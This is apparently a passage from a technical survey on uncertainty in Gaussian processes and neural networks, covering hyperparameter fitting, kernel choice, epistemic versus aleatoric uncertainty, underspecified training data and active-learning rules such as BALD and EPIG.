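If the lengthscale stays fixed and the readings are noise-free, the best amplitude has a simple formula:

$$\hat a = \sqrt{\frac{y^\top K^{-1} y}{n}}$$

where *K* is the covariance matrix for an amplitude of 1. The numerator is the quantity β that widens a Student-t process's band. In the two-point example with a lengthscale of 1, readings of −3 and 3 give an amplitude of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.83 at *x* = 0.5.

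Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, studied how well fitting the amplitude protects against overconfidence when the kernel assumes the wrong smoothness. They considered noise-free readings of a fixed function at more and more points spread evenly over a region. If the function is rougher than the kernel implies, the fitted amplitude grows with the number of points *N* and widens the uncertainty band. For kernels such as the Matérn, they proved that the ratio of the actual error to the model's standard deviation can grow at most about as fast as √*N*, so the model becomes "slowly" overconfident at worst.

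With a fixed amplitude, the ratio can grow much faster. One example is their bound for estimating the integral of a function of one input when the kernel assumes two more orders of smoothness than the function has (roughly, two extra derivatives). Under that bound, going from 10 readings to 100 could make the ratio 100 times worse with a fixed amplitude, but only about three times worse with a fitted one.

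In the paper's experiments, the fitted model did better than these upper bounds. For very smooth functions, the bands are instead too wide. The theorem assumes that the readings fill the region, so it applies to the gaps between samples and gives no guarantee beyond the last reading. It also does not cover a fitted lengthscale.

### What each hyperparameter does between samples and beyond them

The amplitude sets the width of the uncertainty band far from the data. Under a squared exponential kernel, the standard deviation there equals the amplitude. Near noisy readings, the amplitude matters much less. With a single reading and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, raising the amplitude from 1 to 10 raises the model's standard deviation at the reading only from 0.45 to 0.50, compared with a rise from 1 to 10 far away. A user who checks the model only near the data would hardly notice a tenfold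 error in the amplitude.

The lengthscale sets how quickly the uncertainty band widens away from the data. The standard deviation is 80% of the amplitude at one lengthscale from a single noise-free reading, and 99% at two. Several readings together lower the standard deviation somewhat farther out than one reading does. Between samples, the standard deviation depends on the width of the gap in lengthscales, so the same gap of 1 leaves a standard deviation of 0.94 in one row of the table and 0.002 in another.

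As the band widens away from the data, the prediction also returns to the prior mean at about the same rate, so even a wide band can miss the truth. Suppose the kettle owner's readings run from 90 seconds for half a litre to 180 seconds for one litre, and she fits a GP with a mean of 135 seconds, an amplitude of 30 seconds and a lengthscale of half a litre. For five litres in an urn of the same power, the model gives a 95% interval of roughly 75 to 195 seconds, but the real time would be about 900 seconds. The band is as wide as this model allows, but it is centred on 135 seconds, which is less than the time she measured for one litre.

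The noise variance determines how much of the variation in the targets the model attributes to the function. Take the readings −3 and 3 again. One explanation is that the function has an amplitude of 3 and a lengthscale close to zero, and the readings are exact. Another is that the function is zero everywhere and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. Both explanations give the two readings the same marginal likelihood and lead to the same interval for a new reading at 0.5. But the standard deviation of the function there is 3 under the first explanation and 0 under the second, so the uncertainty is all epistemic in the first case and all aleatoric in the second. Repeating the measurement at *x* = 0 would distinguish them, since exact readings would agree.

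With more data, the two explanations usually have different likelihoods, but an optimiser can still stop at the wrong one. In *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization*, Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) trained GPs on standard engineering test functions with two software packages, GPyTorch and their own GP+. On the function that models water flow through a borehole, GPyTorch's default settings often produced a model that predicted little more than the average of the data. GP+ avoided this by rescaling the hyperparameters and starting the search from 16 points. Both packages maximised the marginal likelihood, so the difference came mainly from the search.

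### Kernels that stay confident far from the data

A kernel is stationary if it depends only on the difference between two inputs. The squared exponential and Matérn kernels are stationary, and their correlations fall to zero with distance, so the posterior returns to the prior far from the data. Other kernels allow confident predictions at any distance from the data.

With a linear kernel, the earlier model predicted the value at (10, 10) to within about 0.05. Its error grows in proportion to the distance from the origin, and its prediction keeps rising, whereas a squared exponential model's prediction would return to its average.

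A periodic kernel is stationary too, but its correlations repeat. Inputs any whole number of periods apart have a correlation of 1, so a noise-free reading removes all uncertainty at every later point in the same phase. If the assumed period is slightly wrong, the error accumulates while the uncertainty band stays narrow. For example, the main tide on many coasts has a period of about 12.4 hours. If someone takes one day of readings and sets the period to 12 hours, the forecasts stay confident indefinitely, but after about a week the model predicts high water at low tide.

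Adding or multiplying kernels combines such assumptions. A sum of kernels describes a function that is the sum of independent parts. A periodic kernel multiplied by a squared exponential with a long lengthscale describes a cycle whose shape drifts slowly.

The best-known example is the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, which has a steady rise and a yearly cycle. Rasmussen and Williams fitted a sum of kernels to the monthly averages from 1958 to 2003 and forecast the next twenty years. One kernel modeled a smooth trend, with a fitted lengthscale of 67 years. Another modeled a yearly cycle that drifted with a lengthscale of 90 years, so the cycle's values in the same month twenty years apart still had a correlation of about 0.98. The others modeled medium-term irregularities and noise. The forecast continued the rise and the seasonal swings, with an uncertainty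 band that widened gradually.

Suppose the same record is modeled using a single squared exponential kernel with a lengthscale of a few months, short enough to follow the seasons. The forecast then returns to the prior mean within about a year of the last reading, and the uncertainty band widens to its full width. At the same distance from the data, the composed kernel gives a narrower band because it includes the assumption that the rise and the cycle will continue. A change in emissions could make that assumption false. The trend part of the composed kernel is also a squared exponential, so a forecast several centuries ahead would lose this confidence and return to the prior mean too.

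The choice of prior has a similar effect in some neural networks. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) added fixed random functions to trainable networks and used the spread of those functions as the prior. When the random functions were ordinary small networks, they were close to straight lines, and the uncertainty collapsed in the gaps between clusters of training points. When the random functions approximated a GP with a squared exponential kernel, the uncertainty grew with distance from the data. The comparison used a synthetic GP regression task, which suits the GP-like prior.

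### Models that grow more certain away from the data

Some models have their smallest error bars where there are no data. One example is the relevance vector machine, a regression method designed to keep few basis functions. In its common form, these functions are bumps centered at some of the training inputs, and the prediction is a weighted sum of them. Far from every bump, all the terms are close to zero, so the prediction is close to zero whatever the weights are, and so is its variance.

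Suppose a model is a weighted sum of two squared exponential bumps, centred at 0 and 1, with width 1 and a standard normal prior on each weight. After one reading at each centre, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the posterior standard deviation of the function is 0.40 at *x* = 0, 0.08 at *x* = 3 and 0.0002 at *x* = 5. A user who took these numbers as uncertainty about the target function would conclude that the function is known best far from the readings.

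A model built from a finite set of bump-shaped basis functions is overconfident away from the bumps, even before it sees any data, because its prior contains only functions that vanish there. A Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel avoids this problem because it is equivalent to a model with bumps everywhere, including places without data.

A related failure occurs when someone approximates a GP with a limited number of basis functions to save computation. These are often random waves, called random Fourier features. Unlike bumps, the waves extend across the whole input space, so the prior variance is reasonable everywhere. But a model with 100 waves has only 100 unknown weights, and 100 noise-free readings generally determine all of them, even if every reading comes from one corner of the input space. The posterior variance is then zero everywhere. With noisy readings the variance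 stays above zero, but the approximation still reports much less uncertainty than the full GP once there are many readings relative to the number of waves. Researchers call this variance starvation. A search that measures wherever the uncertainty is highest may then skip regions where it has no readings.

### Fitting near the data and predicting beyond them

Even with a full GP and a successful hyperparameter search, the fit may be good only near the data. In *Implications of Gaussian process kernel mismatch for out-of-distribution data*, Coker and Doshi-Velez (2023) found that learned hyperparameters typically give optimal predictions on test inputs from the training distribution but can give poor ones on out-of-distribution inputs.

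The formula for the marginal likelihood suggests why, because its matrix *K* contains only correlations between pairs of training inputs. If the training inputs span one unit, the targets can show whether correlations up to a distance of one unit are about right. The calculation doesn't include the correlation between the data and a point ten units away, so the model gets it by extending the kernel's formula. In the carbon dioxide record, the seasonal swings can push a single lengthscale towards a few months. With that value, the model predicts well between the readings but discards the trend beyond them.

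Maximising the likelihood also does not reveal that the kernel is a poor choice. Johnson and colleagues give the example of fitting a squared exponential kernel to a function that is not smooth. The procedure finds the best lengthscale for that kernel but does not indicate that another kernel would be better. Comparing the maximised likelihoods of several kernels helps to some extent. In the paper's regression tests, the model with the highest training likelihood had the best test performance or came very close. In its classification tests, this held on only one of four data sets, and on one of the others the kernel with the worst training likelihood gave the best-calibrated GP.

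Coker and Doshi-Velez tried three remedies and found some evidence for two of them. The first learns the function's smoothness with a discrete cosine transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. The second, a Student-t process, rescales the whole uncertainty band by a single factor, so it can correct a band that is too narrow everywhere but not one that widens at the wrong rate. They found no support for the third, deep kernel learning, in which a neural network transforms the inputs before the kernel compares them. The network adds many more parameters to fit, which makes it easier to overfit the training data.

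### Averaging over hyperparameters

Instead of choosing one set of hyperparameters, a fully Bayesian treatment puts a prior on them and averages the predictions over all the values that remain plausible. If θ stands for the hyperparameters and *f*\* for the function's value at the new input, the law of total variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(f_* \mid y) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid y}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f_* \mid y, \theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_{\theta \mid y}\big(\mathbb{E}[f_* \mid y, \theta]\big)$$

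The expectation on the right is the average of the ordinary GP variances, and the targets affect that average only through the weight each θ gets. The other term measures how much the GPs' mean predictions differ, which depends on the targets directly.

Suppose the lengthscale in the two-point example can only be 0.3 or 1, with equal prior probability. The results at *x* = 0.5 are as follows.

| Readings | Posterior weight of lengthscale 0.3 | Predictions with lengthscales 0.3 and 1 | Average variance | Disagreement | Standard deviation |
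|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 44% | 0 and 0 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 3 and 3 | 2.7% | 1.49 and 3.30 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| −3 and 3 | over 99.99% | 0 and 0 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.94 |

With readings of 3 and 3, using only the more probable lengthscale would give a standard deviation of 0.17. Averaging over both lengthscales more than doubles it, mostly because they give different predictions. Readings of 0 and 0 give little information about the lengthscale, so the shorter one keeps nearly half the weight and the band is wide even though the two predictions agree. The inputs are the same in all three rows, so only the targets explain the different widths.

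*Influence of Prior Distributions on Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Inference* (Mutoh and Heo, 2025) uses the same decomposition but calls the average variance aleatoric and the disagreement epistemic. Under the definitions used here, calling the average variance aleatoric is a mistake, because the readings in the table contain no noise and the average variance therefore also reflects uncertainty about the function.

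Recent work generally finds that averaging over hyperparameters widens the error bars and often improves them. *The cosmic tetrarchy* (2026), which uses GPs to reconstruct functions in cosmology, reports larger error bars from the full average than from a single best estimate. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) reports that averaging can give better-calibrated intervals, especially with few readings or many inputs. Many lengthscales remain plausible in those cases, so fixing one discards the most uncertainty. But averaging does not always widen the error bars. For the readings −3 and 3 with an amplitude of 1, the maximum-likelihood lengthscale goes to zero, where the error bars are already at their widest, so averaging can only narrow them.

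The average also depends on the algorithm that computes it and on the prior over the hyperparameters. Mutoh and Heo compared six priors on the lengthscale, most of them with default or example settings from common software. They drew lengthscales from the posterior with a random-walk sampler, which repeatedly proposes a value near the current one and accepts or rejects it. In one test, the GP predicted the simulated electric potential in an air-filled frame. With an inverse-gamma prior and proposals from a uniform distribution, the 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. With proposals from a normal distribution instead, coverage fell to about 40%.

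The choice of proposals should affect how quickly the sampler reaches the posterior, but not the posterior itself. The low coverage therefore probably means that at least one run had not explored the posterior properly. With uniform proposals, a gamma prior gave the smallest prediction errors of the six and also the lowest coverage, so accurate predictions did not indicate reliable intervals.

Researchers also disagree about whether to weight hyperparameters by the marginal likelihood. *Uncertainty Quantification for Free Energy Calculations by Generalized Hierarchical Bayesian Inference* (2026) compared it with a leave-one-out score in a problem from molecular simulation. The reported uncertainty increased as data were added when the marginal likelihood was used, but followed the actual accuracy more consistently with the leave-one-out score.

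With fixed hyperparameters, extra data cannot increase a GP's variance, so the increase must have come from the hyperparameters. An increase can be correct, since the function may turn out to be rougher than earlier readings suggested. In the two-point example, the standard deviation at 0.5 is 0.47 after the reading of −3 alone, with a lengthscale of 1. Adding the reading of 3 and refitting the lengthscale to 0.3 raises it to 0.94. In the free energy study, though, the leave-one-out uncertainty matched the errors better, which counts against the increase there.

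Johnson and colleagues found the opposite weakness when they used a leave-one-out score to choose a single set of hyperparameters. With only five readings per input dimension, this method gave the worst uncertainty estimates of all those tested on every test function but one, because its intervals were too narrow. The two results are compatible because Johnson and colleagues did not average over hyperparameters, but together they give little reason to use either criterion by default.

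Averaging over hyperparameters also covers only the kernels in the chosen family. For the carbon dioxide record, averaging over every lengthscale of a squared exponential kernel would still not forecast the seasonal dip five years ahead, because none of those kernels describes a repeating cycle.

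## Can data show how the function behaves where there are no data?

Data can show how the function behaves in a region without samples only when combined with an assumption that links that region to the sampled one. Without such an assumption, the function could take any value outside the sampled region and still fit the data.

Suppose the kettle owner has ten readings at evenly spaced volumes between half a litre and one litre, and all ten lie exactly on a line that predicts 270 seconds at 1.5 litres. A tenth-degree polynomial also passes through all ten readings but gives 370 seconds at 1.5 litres. Between half a litre and one litre it differs from the line by less than a ten-thousandth of a second, so more readings in that range would not help her choose between them. She has a good reason to prefer the line, since the energy needed to heat water is proportional to its volume. But physicists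 learned that from other experiments, and her ten readings add almost no evidence for it.

In a Gaussian process, the kernel links the function's values where there are data to its values where there are none. Sometimes it provides no such link. In the linear example, every training input lay on a diagonal, and further readings along it never reduced the uncertainty at (0.5, −0.5).

### A hidden bit

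Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example small enough to work out the uncertainty by hand. Inputs and labels are each either 0 or 1. Someone flips a fair coin once and hides the result, *J*. At input 1, the label always equals *J*. At input 0, each label is a fresh fair coin flip, independent of *J*. All the training inputs are 0, and the task is to predict the label at input 1.

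A million training labels are then a million coin flips, and any particular sequence is equally probable whether *J* is 0 or 1. The forecast for input 1 therefore stays at 50%, with one bit of uncertainty, the same as for a fair coin. A single label from input 1 reveals *J* and removes all the uncertainty.

Researchers usually divide predictive uncertainty with a formula based on entropy, which measures how unpredictable something is. With *D* for the data and *Y*\* for the label at the new input, it is

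$$H(Y_* \mid D) = H(Y_* \mid J, D) + I(J; Y_* \mid D)$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The entropy on the right is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew *J*, so it counts as aleatoric. The last term, the mutual information, is how much learning *J* would reduce the uncertainty on average, so it counts as epistemic. In this example the aleatoric term is zero, so the whole bit is epistemic.

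Young also considers a noisy version in which the label at input 1 equals *J* only 90% of the time. The total uncertainty is still one bit, of which 0.47 is aleatoric and 0.53 epistemic. Samples at input 0 don't change either number. One label from input 1 lowers the epistemic part to 0.21 bits on average, and a second lowers it to 0.12.

Real training sets rarely leave a region completely empty. If one training input in a thousand is 1 and there is no noise, the expected epistemic uncertainty at that input is 0.90 bits after 100 samples, 0.37 after 1,000 and less than 0.01 after 5,000. More data from the same source eventually help, but with only 100 samples the uncertainty is almost as high as if input 1 never occurred.

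### More data or different data

Young concludes that calling uncertainty reducible makes no sense without specifying which data someone could collect. Young therefore divides uncertainty into an aleatoric part and two epistemic parts. The first epistemic part, called sample-reducible, disappears with more samples from the training distribution. The second, called mechanism-reducible, disappears only with data from outside that distribution.

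A kettle can involve all three kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the manufacturer sold two versions that behave identically up to 1.2 litres, but one switches to lower power above that to avoid boiling over. The scatter in the owner's measured boiling times at 0.7 litres is aleatoric. Her doubt about the average time at 0.7 litres shrinks as she takes more readings between half a litre and one litre. More readings in that range don't reduce her doubt about which version she owns, because both versions behave the same there. She could settle that by boiling 1.5 litres once or by looking up the model number on the base.

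A single figure for epistemic uncertainty does not distinguish the last two cases, which require different actions. If the figure is high because of the version, taking another hundred readings at 0.7 litres would be a waste of time.

### The value of an observation

Young derives an exact formula for how much a new observation *Z* reduces the epistemic term on average:

$$\text{reduction} = I(J; Z \mid D) - I(J; Z \mid Y_*, D)$$

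The first term is the information that *Z* gives about *J*. The second is the information that *Z* would still give about *J* to someone who already knew the target label. The formula holds because *Z* and *Y*\* together give the same information about *J* in whichever order they are learned. In the noiseless two-region example, the formula gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit for a label from input 1 and 0 − 0 = 0 bits for a label from input 0.

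The second term can be larger than the first, so an observation can increase the epistemic term. In another of Young's examples, *J* and the label *Y*\* are independent coin flips, and *Z* records whether they match. *Z* alone gives no information about *J*, but it reveals *J* to anyone who knows *Y*\*, so its value is −1 bit. The label is as unpredictable after the observation as before, but its one bit of uncertainty now counts as epistemic rather than aleatoric, because knowing *J* would now reveal the label, whereas before the observation it did not help to predict it.

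Young found a similar increase in a Gaussian process experiment with two equally probable hypotheses about the amplitude. Under both, the amplitude was 1 for inputs between −3 and 3, where all the training inputs lay. Outside this range, it stayed at 1 under one hypothesis and grew by 0.25 per unit of distance from the range under the other. The lengthscale was 1 and the noise variance was 0.04. Since the hypotheses agree wherever there are data, no number of samples from this range can favour either one.

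As the number of samples grew from 2 to 32, the epistemic term at *x* = 4 rose at every step, from 0.01154 to 0.01446 nats (1.7% to 2.1% of a bit). These values are averages over ten runs with 2,000 simulated data sets each. The rise was small but far larger than the sampling error.

For example, both hypotheses predict 0 at *x* = 4 before any data. After a noise-free reading of 1 at *x* = 3, one predicts 0.61 and the other 0.76. A label at *x* = 4 would now help more in telling which amplitude is right, so the mutual information between the label and the amplitude has gone up. But the reading also helps predict the function at *x* = 4, because it lowers the standard deviation there from 1 to 0.80 under one hypothesis and from 1.25 to 0.99 under the other.

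Young describes in-distribution data in such cases as worth at most zero. This is true if the only aim is to identify the correct amplitude, but false if the aim is to predict the value at *x* = 4. The paper's formal definition of a predictive problem requires the target to be independent of the training data once *J* is known. Under that condition, an observation of the same kind cannot raise the epistemic term on average. The Gaussian process experiment doesn't meet the condition, because knowing the amplitude doesn't determine the function. If epistemic uncertainty means doubt about the whole function, as it does here, a model with fixed assumptions never expects more data to increase it.

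When the data can distinguish the hypotheses, the epistemic term may rise and then fall. With two candidate lengthscales and a target at a moderate distance, Young found that the term rose until about 12 samples and then declined. Young proposes a test in which a significant fall shows that the training data are informative about the hypotheses. The test detected no fall in any of ten runs with the two amplitudes above, but it detected one in all ten runs where the hypotheses were that the function's variance was 1 everywhere or 4 everywhere. The test requires a list of the hypotheses and an accurate calculation of the epistemic term, and a term that appears flat may be falling slowly.

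### The dispute over "reducible"

Young presents the two-region example as a contradiction between a common measure of epistemic uncertainty, mutual information, and its common definition as the uncertainty that vanishes with more training data. The hidden bit is epistemic by the measure but not by the definition.

The obvious reply is that uncertainty counts as "reducible" if samples from anywhere could reduce it, not only more samples from the same place. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026), for instance, describes epistemic uncertainty as what more data, better measurement or finer modelling could in principle shrink. A label from input 1 counts as more data in this sense, so there is no contradiction.

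Young accepts this but argues that researchers' methods still rely on the narrower meaning. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the distribution they already sample. Researchers validate an estimator by showing that its output falls as the data set grows, and the formula for at least one popular estimator guarantees this fall. The criticism of the validation method is fair, because an estimate that falls in Young's example is wrong. The criticism is weaker against active learning, where an algorithm chooses which inputs to label, because a well-designed algorithm will choose input 1 if it is available.

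Recent papers use "epistemic" in incompatible ways. *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data* (2026) defines epistemic uncertainty as a model's excess error over the best possible prediction. This error vanishes as the sample grows if the learning algorithm is consistent, meaning that it converges to the truth. In Young's example, no algorithm trained only on input 0 is consistent at input 1. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026) treats uncertainty as aleatoric if further annotation under the same protocol cannot remove it. By that rule, uncertainty about the hidden bit would be aleatoric, even though a single label from input 1 would remove it. *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* (2026) describes a systems-engineering modelling scheme that includes a category for irreducible epistemic uncertainty.

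Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, criticises the same definition for a different reason. Many settings of a large network's weights produce the same function, so some uncertainty about the weights remains however much data there is. But this uncertainty need not affect any prediction, whereas Young's hidden bit decides the label the model has to predict.

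The idea that reducibility depends on the data someone can collect predates Young's paper. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, which Young does not cite, defines reducible uncertainty as the expected reduction under a stated policy for acquiring data. It adds that the policy stops mattering in the long run if the model is correct, the updating is exact and the policy samples the whole input space densely. A policy that samples only input 0 fails the last condition. Young claims credit only for the proofs, the formula and the experiments.

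Young's paper is a single-author preprint, and no published reply seems to have appeared by October 2026. Readers can check the two-region result themselves, because its proof takes only a few lines. The evidence for the paper's broader claims about what practitioners assume is a handful of cited papers.

### Underspecified training data

The same problem appears in practice when two cues coincide throughout the training data. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the example of a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. In every training image, the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. A classifier that recognises the animals and one that recognises the backgrounds both score 100% on the training images and on any test images from the same source, but they give opposite answers for a cow in the desert.

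In one data set of chest X-rays, many of the patients with a collapsed lung had already been treated with a chest drain. A classifier can learn to rely on the drain and score well on test images from the same hospital records. It then does worse on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

Lee and colleagues call such data underspecified, an idea they take from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). They consider all candidate functions whose average error on the training distribution is at most a small number ε. This set resembles the version space described earlier, but allows some error. Test data from the training distribution cannot distinguish between these functions, because they all predict nearly the same labels there.

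Ordinary training returns only one of these functions, usually one that relies on the most conspicuous cue. According to Lee and colleagues, training several networks separately may not help, since each tends to rely on the same simple cue. Their method, DivDis, instead trains one network with several output units, called heads, to learn different functions. Each head must predict the training labels correctly, and the heads' predictions on unlabelled images from the new setting must be statistically independent.

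Training the heads to be independent works better than rewarding disagreement, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another on the new images would disagree with it completely while relying on the same cue. After training, a person labels a few of the new images on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right.

In a simple test, the training points lay in two opposite quadrants of a plane, so either coordinate alone predicted the label. Two heads first fit these points and then came to rely on different features. With 20 heads, the method found straight boundaries that covered the whole range consistent with the data.

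Lee and colleagues also tested tasks in which the misleading cue matched the label in every training example. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis was more accurate than two methods that fine-tuned an existing network on 128 such labels. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, DivDis improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background by more than 15%.

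So few labels are enough because they are only used to choose between functions the network has already learned. But both the unlabelled images and the labels come from the new setting, so the method uses data from outside the original training data, as Young's analysis requires. It also works only if one of the heads has learned the right function, and having two heads doesn't guarantee that. Training increases disagreement between the heads, so the amount of disagreement depends partly on how strongly it does so. The disagreement is useful for deciding which images to label, but it isn't a probability of error.

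### Choosing where to collect data

If different data are needed, an algorithm has to choose them. The most widely used rule in Bayesian active learning is BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), which picks the input whose label is expected to give the most information about the model's parameters. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) points out that much of this information may be irrelevant to the predictions someone wants to make.

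Their example uses a Gaussian process with a noise variance of 1, and only predictions for inputs between 0 and 1 matter. Suppose someone takes ten readings at 10, 20 and so on up to 100. The kernel makes these inputs practically uncorrelated, so each reading gives half a bit of information about the function, and the set's BALD score is five bits. But the correlation between the nearest reading and any input of interest is below 10⁻³⁵, so the readings are useless for the predictions that matter. With more readings, spaced still further apart, the information about the function grows without limit while the information about the relevant predictions goes to zero.

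They propose a different rule, the expected predictive information gain (EPIG). It requires a target distribution, which specifies the inputs where predictions will be needed. The score of a candidate input *x* with label *y* is

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\big[\, I(y; y_* \mid x, x_*) \,\big]$$

where *x*\* is a random input from the target distribution and *y*\* is its label. To see the difference, add an input 2 to Young's example, with a second hidden bit that decides the label only there. If all the predictions of interest are at input 1, EPIG gives input 1 a score of one bit and input 2 a score of zero. BALD gives both one bit.

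Bickford Smith and colleagues compared BALD and EPIG on a two-dimensional classification task with a pool of 100,000 unlabelled points and a budget of 50 labels, repeating the experiment 100 times. BALD did much worse than choosing points at random, because it kept selecting extreme points that had little to do with the task. It did even worse with larger pools, which contain more extreme points. EPIG did far better than BALD. It also had a large advantage when the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and the pool contained all ten digits. On some more conventional data sets, the two rules performed about equally well.

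Engineers face the same choice when they test materials. *Constitutive-Set Mechanics* (2026) notes that the candidate laws for a material's behaviour may disagree strongly at a degree of stretch that the finished structure never reaches. An experiment at that stretch rules out some of the laws without improving any prediction about the structure.

Young's formula leads to a similar rule, which is to choose the observation that most reduces the epistemic term. Young presents the subtracted term as missing from information-gain rules. That is true of BALD, but a variant called JEPIG, described in *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021), already subtracts from BALD any information that would remain unknown once the test labels were known. Young's formula can also be rewritten as

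$$I(Z; Y_* \mid D) - I(Z; Y_* \mid J, D)$$

The first term is EPIG for a single target. The second is zero whenever *J* accounts for all the dependence between the observation and the target, so the two rules then give the same score, as in the two-region example. They differ in the amplitude experiment, where EPIG gives a reading at *x* = 3 a positive score because it improves the prediction at *x* = 4, while Young's rule gives it a negative score. EPIG is the better guide for someone who cares about the prediction.

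Both BALD and EPIG calculate information from the model's own assumptions, so neither can detect uncertainty that the model leaves out. For example, a model might assume that the labels at inputs 0 and 1 come from the same coin, whose bias is unknown. After a thousand roughly even flips at input 0, it assigns nearly all its probability to the coin being close to fair. It forecasts 50% at input 1, as would a model that includes the hidden bit. But it treats nearly all of this uncertainty as aleatoric, and the information it predicts from a label at input 1 is less than a thousandth of a bit. Both rules would therefore give a low score to the one label that would settle the question.

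## Do neural networks' uncertainty estimates follow the function, the data or the training procedure?

For an extremely wide network trained on a regression task, the uncertainty depends on the training inputs and the network's architecture. In an ensemble, it also depends on the size of the random starting weights. The target values do not affect it, as is also true for a Gaussian process with fixed hyperparameters. Ordinary networks adapt their internal features to the targets, so the targets can affect their uncertainty, and the exact results for extremely wide networks no longer apply.

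### From a wide network to a kernel

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior over its weights, which is updated on the data to give a posterior. Each setting of the weights defines a function, so a prior over weights is also a prior over functions. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, Francesco D'Angelo and Christian Henning credit Radford Neal with showing in 1996 that the prior over functions becomes a Gaussian process when a network has one hidden layer with infinitely many units. Researchers extended the result to deeper networks in 2018.

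Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies an activation function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's output is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its own random weight. These contributions are independent, and their variance is inversely proportional to the number of units, so the variance of the total stays finite. By the central limit theorem, the sum becomes Gaussian as the number of units grows. By the same argument, the outputs at several inputs become jointly Gaussian, which is the defining property of a GP.

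The covariance between the outputs at two inputs is the product of a unit's activations at those inputs, averaged over its random incoming weights. In a deeper network, the Gaussian outputs of one layer feed the next, and the calculation repeats. This covariance function, the kernel, therefore depends on the activation function, the number of layers and the variances of the weights and biases, all set before training. With Gaussian noise, the usual posterior variance formula then applies, so the targets don't affect the width of the error bars.

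### Similarity in a ReLU network

For one hidden layer of ReLU units without biases, the kernel is, up to a constant,

$$k(x,x') = \frac{\|x\|\,\|x'\|}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big)$$

where θ is the angle between the two inputs as seen from the origin. The correlation depends only on this angle. It is 1 for inputs in the same direction, 0.32 at a right angle and 0 for opposite directions.

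Suppose the readings are exact in the earlier example, where the training inputs lay on a diagonal from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1).

| Query | Distance to nearest training input | Share of the prior variance that the data remove |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 12.7 | 100% |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.72 | 10% |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.28 | 0% |

The model learns nothing about the nearest query, which is on the opposite side of the origin from the readings. Every unit that is active at an input is inactive at the opposite one, so the readings give no information about the output weights used there. The model is certain at (10, 10) because a ReLU network without biases gives ten times the output for ten times the input. At the origin its output is zero whatever the weights are, so its uncertainty there is zero even before it has any data. Biases make these effects less extreme, but the outputs at two points far from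 the origin in the same direction still have a correlation close to 1.

### Exact inference on two clusters

D'Angelo and Henning tested whether a Bayesian network's uncertainty is high wherever the training inputs are sparse. Researchers often assume that it is, and tend to blame failures on the approximations needed to compute the posterior. To rule out that explanation, D'Angelo and Henning used infinitely wide networks, whose posterior can be computed exactly. They treated the task as regression, with training inputs drawn from two Gaussian clusters on a plane. They measured uncertainty as the posterior standard deviation of the function, which excludes the noise.

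With a squared exponential kernel, the map of this standard deviation followed the clusters closely. The posterior variance under that kernel is a constant minus a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training inputs, which resembles a standard estimate of the input density. With the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network, the map did not follow the clusters. The resemblance to a density estimate no longer holds there because the prior variance differs from place to place and D'Angelo and Henning could not relate the kernel to any measure of distance.

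Changing the architecture can also restore the match. With a cosine activation function, the kernel came close to the squared exponential and the map looked almost the same as before. The uncertainty of a network built from bump-shaped units also tracked the clusters, but it faded towards the edges of the map, where the prior contains few bumps.

Real networks have finitely many units, and their exact posterior can't be computed in practice. D'Angelo and Henning approximated it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to sample weights and is slower but usually more accurate than other methods. Even at moderate widths, the maps resembled those of the corresponding infinite networks, so poor approximation is unlikely to explain the mismatch, at least in two dimensions. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) say in an earlier workshop paper, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically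 good at out-of-distribution detection?*, that the computation required limited their experiments to low-dimensional problems.

The later paper adds a test on images of handwritten digits, using an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and 1,000 training images per task. The most uncertain test digit had a much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain image from a clothing data set. Comparing these two extremes shows that the ranges overlap, but not how often a digit is wrongly ranked as more uncertain than a clothing image.

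The prior on the weights affects uncertainty estimates as much as the architecture does. In a one-dimensional example, D'Angelo and Henning sampled the same network under two priors, one with a variance that shrinks as the layer gets wider and one with a fixed variance. Both fitted the data well, but their uncertainties away from the data were very different. With a fixed variance on the output weights, a layer of 100 units has a prior standard deviation ten times that of a single unit, so the layer's width sets the prior's amplitude even if nobody intended it to. Some methods adjust the weight prior to imitate a chosen GP, but only within a region that the user specifies in advance, which is a limitation when the concern is inputs nobody anticipated.

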